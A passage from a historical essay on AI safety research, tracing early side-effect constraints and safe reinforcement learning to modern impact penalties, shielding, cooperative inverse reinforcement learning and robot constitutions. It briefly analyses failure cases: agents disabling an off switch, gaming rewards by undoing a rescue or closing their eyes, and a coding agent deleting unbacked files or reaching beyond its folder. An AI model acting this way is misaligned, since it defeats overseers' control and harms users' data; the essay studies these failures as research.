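Most of these omissions are easy to defend. Altman's linear programs have no obvious bearing on a superintelligent machine, and Gordon's agents did not use reinforcement learning. Leaving out Fox and Das's book is harder to defend, because the book dealt with software agents in hazardous settings, and Sotala and Yampolskiy devoted a section of their survey to proposals for constraining a machine's behaviour from outside. Sotala and Yampolskiy also wanted better formal verification, so that a self-modifying machine could check that a change did not threaten its motivation to follow its original goals. Gordon had worked on a small version of this problem, with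 a fixed list of properties instead of a motivation.

The omission of Perkins and Barto from García and Fernández's survey is the hardest to explain. Perkins and Barto's 2002 paper has "safe reinforcement learning" in its title, and it gives guarantees that hold while the agent learns, which is part of the survey's definition of the subject. García and Fernández knew of Barto, since they cite his textbook and his later work on learning from a supervisor. The omission may come from how they organised the field. They divided it into methods that change what the agent maximises and methods that change how it explores. Outside knowledge could guide exploration through initial examples, demonstrations or a teacher's advice. Perkins and Barto instead gave the agent a set of actions that the designer had already proved safe, which fits none of these three well.

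The survey does include learners that ask for help, an idea it traces to a 1997 report by Jeffery Clouse. The learner decides when it needs advice, and the teacher supplies an action only when asked. This resembles Friday's questions to its user, but Friday also had to work out how long to wait for an answer and what to do if none came. The survey does not mention any research on that problem.

García and Fernández hoped that their survey would be a starting point for newcomers, and it seems to have become one. UPDF, a document website, listed 1,719 citations for the survey as of 13 June 2026. That count measures the survey's reach, not interest in the early papers it cites, but researchers who started from the survey had to find Perkins and Barto's work elsewhere.

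### Possible reasons for the neglect

AI's move from logic to statistics may explain why some of the early methods were left behind, but it does not explain every case. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes how the adoption of probabilistic representations and statistical learning brought AI closer to statistics, control theory and other fields. Spears's career followed the same course. The move probably explains much of what happened to Weld and Etzioni's planner, which could not represent chance. It does not explain what happened to the work of Perkins and Barto, who combined reinforcement learning with control theory, or of Pynadath and Tambe, who used Markov decision processes. A line of work could also survive a change of method, as it did when the NASA researchers kept Gordon's question but replaced her logic.

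There may also have been too few agents in use for anyone to need such constraints. In the other 2014 interview with MIRI, Fox said that simple household robots and the "nursebots" then on trial in hospitals could do so little that standard safety engineering was probably enough for them. García and Fernández justified their subject by pointing to the growing number of robots. This would explain why the work survived in aerospace, where a failure of an adaptive controller can bring down an aircraft. But Spears told MIRI that autonomy was already outpacing safety, especially in commercial products outside transport, and Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed to the stock market crash of May 2010, to which rapid automated trading had contributed. By then some programs could do serious damage before anyone reacted. We can only guess whether researchers would have turned to the early papers if more such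 programs had been in use.

The reference lists provide more direct evidence that researchers worked in separate groups. Many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published grew out of discussions on the extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. *AI Risk & Opportunity* notes that the list's early discussions were private by agreement among the subscribers, so a planning researcher could not have found them in a library. The groups also used different words. Someone searching for "Friendly AI" would not find "dont-disturb", and someone interested in "safe exploration" might never try "Asimovian". This separation made relevant work easy to miss, but did not make missing it inevitable. Perkins and Barto used exactly the vocabulary of the survey that left them out, and Spears cited work on planning, social laws and superintelligence in a single chapter.

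Asimov's name may also have put off serious researchers. Fox told MIRI that, as far as he could see, most people working in AI either considered safety irrelevant to interesting scientific questions or dismissed it as "just science fiction". Murphy and Woods complained that the media often discussed robots in terms of the three laws, and urged roboticists to resist public pressure to do the same.

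However, Weld and Etzioni, Gordon, and Pynadath and Tambe alluded to Asimov or his First Law in their titles without obvious harm. Gordon's paper won a publication award from her laboratory and attracted NASA's interest, and Tambe taught a popular course on AI and science fiction. Fox was also giving an impression, not the result of a survey. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), notes from an interview with a leading machine learning researcher, records a different impression, that the AI community was concerned about the risks of advanced AI to society. The two views are compatible if researchers worried about the risks in general but did not let the worry affect their daily work, which was what Fox had asked of them.

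Fox and Spears both gave more weight to money. Fox said that testing a drug for safety is expensive and may reveal that the drug does not work very well, and he thought the same was true of AI products. Spears said that leading software companies released unfinished versions and expected the public to find the faults. She told MIRI that DARPA and other agencies wanted to fund research on safe adaptation, and called the topic "low-hanging fruit". If she was right, researchers could have found funding, but companies had little reason to use the results. She expected government regulation to be their main incentive, and wanted it in place before a disaster showed the need for it.

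## Old ideas in new agents, 2016 to 2026

In 2016, machine learning researchers returned to Weld and Etzioni's 1994 question of how an agent can do its job without damaging everything else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems about accidents, starting with negative side effects. Its running example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

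"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) cites Weld and Etzioni only in a list of related efforts near the end, as a proposal to formalise Asimov's First Law that dealt mainly with classical planning. Its discussion of side effects does not mention their 1994 constraints, and the paper treats side effects as a topic with relatively little prior work.

### Side effects without a list

Amodei and colleagues wanted a general penalty for changing the environment, because a designer cannot list every accident a robot might cause. A designer might penalise the robot for breaking a vase but not foresee that it could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall. They reasoned that side effects are probably bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

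"Change" is hard to define when penalising an agent for changing its environment. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) considers penalising the agent's influence, measured by how many different futures its actions can select. It notes that a button that cuts the power to a million homes would then count for very little, since the agent can only press it or not. The penalty might also lead the agent to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

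Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that an agent could compute. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure counts lost possibilities. Write $R(x;y)$ for the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In its simplest form, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from $x$ to $y$. Then

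$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\bigl(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\bigr),$$

which is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $\mathcal S$.

Suppose a room contains a vase and a mug, and ignore the robot's position. Each object is either whole or broken, so there are four states. While both are whole, the robot can reach all four. Once it has broken the vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which the vase is whole, so $d=0.5$. Breaking the mug instead also gives $d=0.5$. Let $\beta$ be 3, and suppose the user has written a dont-disturb constraint that protects the vase but has forgotten the mug.

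| Route | Reward | Penalty | Net reward | Does the constraint allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the vase, breaking it | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 | No |
| Past the mug, breaking it | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Around both | 9 | 0 | 9 | Yes |

A robot that maximises reward under the constraint breaks the mug. The robot with the penalty goes around both objects, although nobody told it that either mattered. As with the wet floor, doubling the rewards makes it take a short route instead, which then nets 18.5 against 18 for the detour. If the only way through leads past the vase, the penalised robot breaks the vase for a net reward of 8.5 at the original rewards, while the constrained robot refuses the job.

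Krakovna and colleagues wanted to discourage irreversible changes without forbidding them all. A robot should walk around a vase, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much the user wanted it. With a penalty instead, the robot can avoid breaking the vase and still make the omelette if the reward for the omelette is large enough, so the designer has to choose a suitable weight for the penalty.

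Krakovna and colleagues also wanted the penalty to grow with the damage. An earlier measure gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that had broken one vase received no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability only partly fixes this. If every combination of whole and broken vases is a separate state, and all states count equally, breaking $k$ vases gives a penalty of $1-2^{-k}$. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two, and just under 1 for a hundred. After ten, breaking another adds less than 0.0005. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people. This might correct the problem, but people would again have to do some of the work of specifying what matters.

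The paper's introduction also mentions an agent that should remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. This example closely resembles Weld and Etzioni's softbot, but the reference list does not include their 1994 paper.

### What to compare the world with

Weld and Etzioni measured change from the moment the user gave a command. That works if the agent is the only cause of change, but Krakovna and colleagues showed how it can fail when there are other causes. In their small simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. If the agent is penalised for any departure from the starting state, it takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi.

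Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this but creates a different problem. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a conveyor belt and break. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the rescued vase counts as a side effect. The agent takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

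They solved this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, and by simulating what follows in both cases so that the penalty includes delayed damage. The agent is then penalised once for each change and gains nothing by undoing a rescue. With this baseline, an agent using relative reachability behaved well in both tests and in a third, where it had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

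The results are averages over 20 runs in tiny grid worlds. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues picked the weight that did best on a score hidden from the agent, which included the side effects being tested. A designer can tune the weight this way only after deciding what counts as damage in at least some cases. Krakovna and colleagues also noted that doing nothing is a poor standard of comparison for some jobs. If a driver lets go of the wheel on a winding road, the car crashes, so an agent that spills coffee in the car while steering would count as harmless compared with doing nothing.

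### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured lost goals instead of lost states. Their agent has a main reward function $R$ and several auxiliary ones, $R_1,\dots,R_n$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could still collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. The agent maximises

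$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

An action is expensive if it greatly changes how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary goals. They called this *attainable utility preservation*.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 randomly generated reward functions, but found that five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. They attribute this to many goals depending on the same things. A crate stuck in a corner interferes with many possible tasks, so an agent that preserves its ability to do arbitrary tasks will probably also preserve its ability to do a task its designer forgot to specify.

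The penalty also applies when an action makes the agent *more* able to pursue other goals. This matters when somebody is about to switch the agent off. An agent that disables its off switch gains years in which to pursue every goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it.

A simple version still failed this test because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent remains on, with $\gamma=0.996$. The goal's value is 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step before doing so. Because this difference is so small, the agent disables the switch. Turner and colleagues fixed this by simulating several steps of inaction, during which the agent would be shut down and the goal's value would fall to zero.

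In a comparison of seven agents in five grid worlds, only one behaved well in all five. It penalised gains as well as losses and compared acting with inaction over several steps. An ordinary Q-learner behaved well in two worlds, and the version of relative reachability tested behaved well in three. The successful agent planned with a perfect model of its world, which a simpler version of it did not need.

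Turner and colleagues cited Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs but set that approach aside because a designer may not be able to specify all the relevant constraints. They did not cite Weld and Etzioni, whose method has the same limitation.

Designers still had to choose the penalty's weight $\lambda$ by judgement. Reaching the goal ends the run and removes every other opportunity, so the penalty reduces the value of a goal worth 1 to $1-\lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight while the agent works, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also replaces the $Q$-values with arbitrary scoring functions. The designer no longer has to guess the weight, but individual violations can still occur, as in a constrained MDP.

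### Planners that protect other agents' goals

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues brought the subject back to classical planning with *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), which they presented at the AAAI conference, as Weld and Etzioni had presented their paper in 1994. They wrote that incompletely specified objectives seemed to be an "overlooked topic" in the planning literature. They did not cite the 1994 paper, but they did cite 2017 work, co-written by Tennenholtz, on using social laws to stop one planning agent from blocking another.

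They defined three kinds of side effect:

- A *fluent side effect* is a changed fact that the goal did not ask for. (A fluent is a fact that can change.)
- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could reach some goal before the plan but cannot afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's existing way of reaching its goal no longer works, even if a different way is still open.

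In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and animals cannot cross the oil. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three patches, and if it chooses the right ones, the tree and the fountain remain accessible. The raccoon can still reach the fountain but has to take a different path, so it suffers a policy side effect but not a goal side effect.

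To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues rewrote the problem so that an existing planner could solve it. Once the truck has reached its goal, the planner must check off every fact in an extra step, which adds a penalty of 1 if the fact has changed. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty is then the one with the fewest fluent side effects. For goal side effects, the planner saves a copy of the final state and searches from it for a way for each of the other agents to reach its goal, adding a penalty for every goal it gives up.

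Weld and Etzioni's two-phase cleanup could send a delivery robot across fresh snow even when there was a clear path. A planner that penalizes leaving tracks while it chooses the route will take the path instead. But it has to search for the best plan, which is the computation Weld and Etzioni wanted to avoid.

Klassen and colleagues tested four planners. The totals below cover ten problems. They exclude two extra versions of one problem, which only added irrelevant objects.

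| What the planner minimises | Facts changed beyond the goal | Other agents' plans blocked, out of 52 | Other agents' goals blocked, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond ordinary planning | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked plans | Not reported | 11 | Not reported |
| Blocked goals | Not reported | Not reported | 1 |

Minimising change was a poor way to protect the other agents. In one problem, it reduced the number of changed facts from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Ordinary planning was also faster, taking about half a second per problem, while the other methods took between 5 and 97 seconds, not counting the time to rewrite the problem.

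Looking at other agents' abilities also corrects a weakness in attainable utility preservation. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, so the robot's own goals are safe even though a shorter colleague can no longer get the tool. The user no longer has to name every vase, but somebody must list the goals to protect, which means guessing what other people may want to do. The planner may sacrifice a goal that is not on the list to save one that is. The method also assumes that the other agents wait until the first has finished.

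In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise expected the problem to grow as programs learn planners' models of the world from data. When the same person writes the goal and the model, the model usually contains only facts that matter to the goal. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may not know which facts it contains, or may expect the planner to fill in common sense. They also saw an advantage in learned models, which may include facts, such as whether a vase is broken, that a planner can use to detect damage nobody had thought of.

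The closest modern relative of dont-disturb may be an *avoid condition*, a formula that must stay false throughout a plan. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) worked on how to find a safe plan efficiently, a question Weld and Etzioni could not answer. Their planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to a violation, so it can abandon them early. In a large experiment, this often did better than simply discarding each state where the formula is true. An avoid condition is stricter than dont-disturb, which allows violations that already existed when the agent started.

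### Blocking unsafe actions as the agent learns

Gordon's agents checked a new plan before using it. *Shielding* instead lets the agent learn any behavior and uses a filter, or shield, to block unsafe actions when the agent attempts them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build a shield automatically from a simplified model of the environment and safety rules in temporal logic, the kind of language Gordon used.

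In Gordon's rover example, her method would reject the lander's plan to keep transmitting, because it could lead the team to a state in which rover I had to deliver and the lander could either pause or transmit, which was forbidden. A shield would instead remove only the option to transmit in that state. The lander would pause for one step, rover I would deliver and return to receiving, and the lander could then transmit again.

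A shield has to look beyond the next action. If the lander had no option to pause, it would be too late to intervene once the team reached that state, so the shield would have to block an earlier action that led there. One can find these actions by working backwards from the forbidden states and marking every state from which the agent might be unable to avoid them. This requires a model of the environment but no knowledge of how the learner works, which is useful when the learner is a large neural network that nobody can analyse.

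Blocking works only for rules that a particular action can break. Gordon's other rule required the lander to receive eventually after every delivery by rover F. With the shield in place, the team could alternate forever between the two states just described, with F delivering at every step and the lander never receiving. No single step breaks this rule, so the shield has nothing to block. If a designer set a deadline, such as requiring the lander to receive within ten steps, the shield could intervene before the deadline became impossible to meet.

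Gordon had objected to run-time checks because the behaviour left after blocking might be useless. In the 2017 experiments, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most of them learned better. This agrees with Shapiro's finding that an agent with fewer options learns faster. The 2017 results do not disprove Gordon's objection, since a poorly chosen rule can still leave an agent stuck. The designer also needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, so shielding has the same basic requirement as Perkins and Barto's method.

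Research on shields continues. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) concerns environments with an element of chance, which Gordon's method could not represent. In these environments, small risks add up over a run, as they do from day to day under Geibel's limit, so limiting the risk of each action separately is not enough. A guarantee for the whole run must account for the risks the agent has already taken and those still to come.

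### A reward that only the person knows

In 2002, Shapiro and Shachter proved that a designer can always build an aligned reward function from what an agent observes and does. Amodei and colleagues described a similar result in 2016 without citing Shapiro and Shachter. They noted that some reward function of actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but that it is often too complicated to use. Their example was a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes.

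*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed that a robot should learn a person's reward function while working with them. It defined value alignment as a two-player game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is.

In the notation of *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), the game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a probability $T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R)$ for each next state. The human's objective is a parameter $\theta$, and $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting state and of each possible $\theta$. Both players try to maximise

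$$E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_H,a_R;\theta)\Bigr].$$

As in Ng and Russell's original method, the robot treats the person's actions as evidence about $\theta$. Ng and Russell assumed that the person acted as if nobody were watching, but in the cooperative game the person has a reason to choose actions that teach the robot about $\theta$.

For example, suppose the owner of a two-storey building wants help with cleaning. There are two types of owner, and the robot considers them equally likely:

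| Type of owner | Value of a clean kitchen | Value of a clean hall | Value of a clean office |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The owner cleans one room downstairs. The robot watches, then has time to clean either the hall or the office upstairs, where there is no kitchen. If the owner acts as if she were alone, she cleans the kitchen whichever type she is. The robot learns nothing about her type and has to guess, so the expected total is $10+4.5=14.5$.

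If both players understand that they are cooperating, an owner of type A can clean the hall instead. She loses 1 point, but the robot now knows that she cares about halls. It then earns 9 upstairs, for a total of 18. An owner of type B still cleans the kitchen. The robot infers that she is not type A and cleans the office, which brings the total to 19. The average rises to 18.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person who acts optimally in isolation may not act optimally in the game. They also showed that one can solve the game as a Markov decision process whose state is only partly visible, though this is still hard to compute. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger games solvable and tested the method on a simulated cooking task, where a human who taught through her choices of ingredient achieved more with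 the robot than one who did not. The paper acknowledges that the field was still far from solving value alignment in the real world.

The robot's inference depends on a correct model of the person. If an owner of type A does not know about the convention and cleans the kitchen, the robot wrongly concludes that she is type B and cleans an office she does not care about. The person's real objective must also be among those the robot considers possible. This weakness can make the robot less willing to let people switch it off, and Turner and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Ryan Carey about it.

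Yudkowsky's 2001 design had the same basic structure as the cooperative game. The game supplied the mathematics that his proposal lacked, but only for a known set of possible objectives. Unlike Shapiro and Shachter's method, it does not require the user to judge every combination of observations and actions before the robot starts work.

### Asimov's laws as prompts

Weld and Etzioni gave up on a general law against harm because no program could determine what "harm" meant. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, have made researchers more willing to write rules in ordinary English. A *constitution*, in this sense, is a list of such rules that a model uses to choose or judge actions.

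*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes Asimov's laws among its hand-written constitutions and cites "Runaround" as their source. A second version includes the Zeroth Law, which Asimov added in 1985 to forbid a robot to harm humanity as a whole. This law overrides the others, so a robot may injure a person if obeying the First Law would harm humanity.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) compares many constitutions, including the three laws, the four laws, the Hippocratic Oath and a rule amounting to little more than "do no harm". It also includes versions that Gemini, Google's language model, helped amend. Automatic amendment makes adding and testing rules much easier than it was for Clarke, but each added rule still introduces new terms to interpret.

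*Emergent Alignment* (2026) uses the four laws in two ways. It prompts a language model to check whether an answer violates any of them, and it separately prompts the model to comply with all four in its own answer without mentioning them. The first is closer to Weld and Etzioni's filter, because the check comes after the model has proposed something. The second is an instruction, and its effect depends on how well the model follows it.

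The prompt's First Law forbids injury to people "except where such orders would conflict with the Zeroth Law", although the First Law does not mention any orders. The exception seems to come from the Second Law. A language model can probably infer the intended meaning, whereas a classical planner could not have used the sentence at all. But the same flexibility allows the model to interpret a correctly written law in a way its author did not intend. The Zeroth Law is particularly risky because anyone who persuades the model that humanity will benefit gives it a reason to set the First Law aside.

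### The disk-space request again

The softbot's old task is a useful test for these methods. Suppose a user asks a coding agent (a language model that can write and run commands) to bring disk use below 90%. The disk holds a paper with no backup.

Weld and Etzioni's planner had a description of every effect of every command, but a coding agent can write a new script whose effects nobody has described. A script meant to empty a temporary folder may delete everything on the disk if the variable that holds the folder's name is blank. A filter that checks the text of the command could easily miss this, but a filter in the file system would catch it, because every deletion has to pass through it. Such a filter could enforce the 1994 rule, that a file must exist either on disk or in the archive, without analyzing the agent or its script. It would also need to cover overwriting, which the original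 rule left out.

The planner also relied on the archive command always working. The file system can instead compare the two copies before it permits the deletion. Automatic snapshots of earlier file versions do not solve the problem alone, because a snapshot on the same disk keeps the old data, and deleting the paper frees no space until somebody removes the snapshot too. The agent then has to copy the data elsewhere, as the softbot planned to do.

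A third assumption was that only the agent changed the world. If several people share the disk, one of them may be about to use a file that the agent has archived. The archive rule protects the file's contents but doesn't prevent the disruption to that person's work. Klassen and colleagues' approach would help if the agent knew what the person was trying to do. If the agent also has a password for another computer, it may try to free space there. A rule that limits the agent to one folder is easy to state exactly, and ordinary access permissions can enforce it.

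A reachability penalty would favour the right plan without any list, because deleting an archived file is reversible and deleting the only copy is not. But it would penalise deleting a worthless temporary file just as it penalises deleting the paper, and after several permanent losses it would hardly deter the next. A written law against harm might lead the agent to recognise that a file called paper.tex is probably important, which neither the penalty nor the archive rule can do. The agent could also mistake a valuable file for a worthless one. The safest design would use the archive rule to prevent permanent loss, permissions to set the limits of the job, and the model's judgement for choices within those limits. The old constraints work well here because a program can test whether a copy exists and whether a file is outside the folder.

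### Who cited whom

| Early idea | Later method | Citation of the early work | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni's limits on side effects | Penalties for lost states or goals | Amodei and colleagues cite it; Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues do not | The user does not have to list what to protect |
| Dont-disturb and restore in classical planning | Planners that minimise side effects | Klassen and colleagues do not cite it | The planner considers other agents' goals and plans |
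| Social laws | Methods for checking the laws of planning agents | Klassen and colleagues cite 2017 work that Tennenholtz co-wrote | A program can test whether a law prevents agents from blocking one another |
| Gordon's checks on learned plans | Shielding | Not established | The filter works without knowledge of the learner |
| Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The 2018 paper on solving larger games cites it | The person can teach, and the robot expects her to |
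| Shapiro and Shachter's aligned reward functions | Work on misleading rewards | Amodei and colleagues do not cite it | The later work connects the problem to modern learning systems |
| Asimov's laws | Constitutions for robots and language models | *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* cites "Runaround" | A language model interprets the words |
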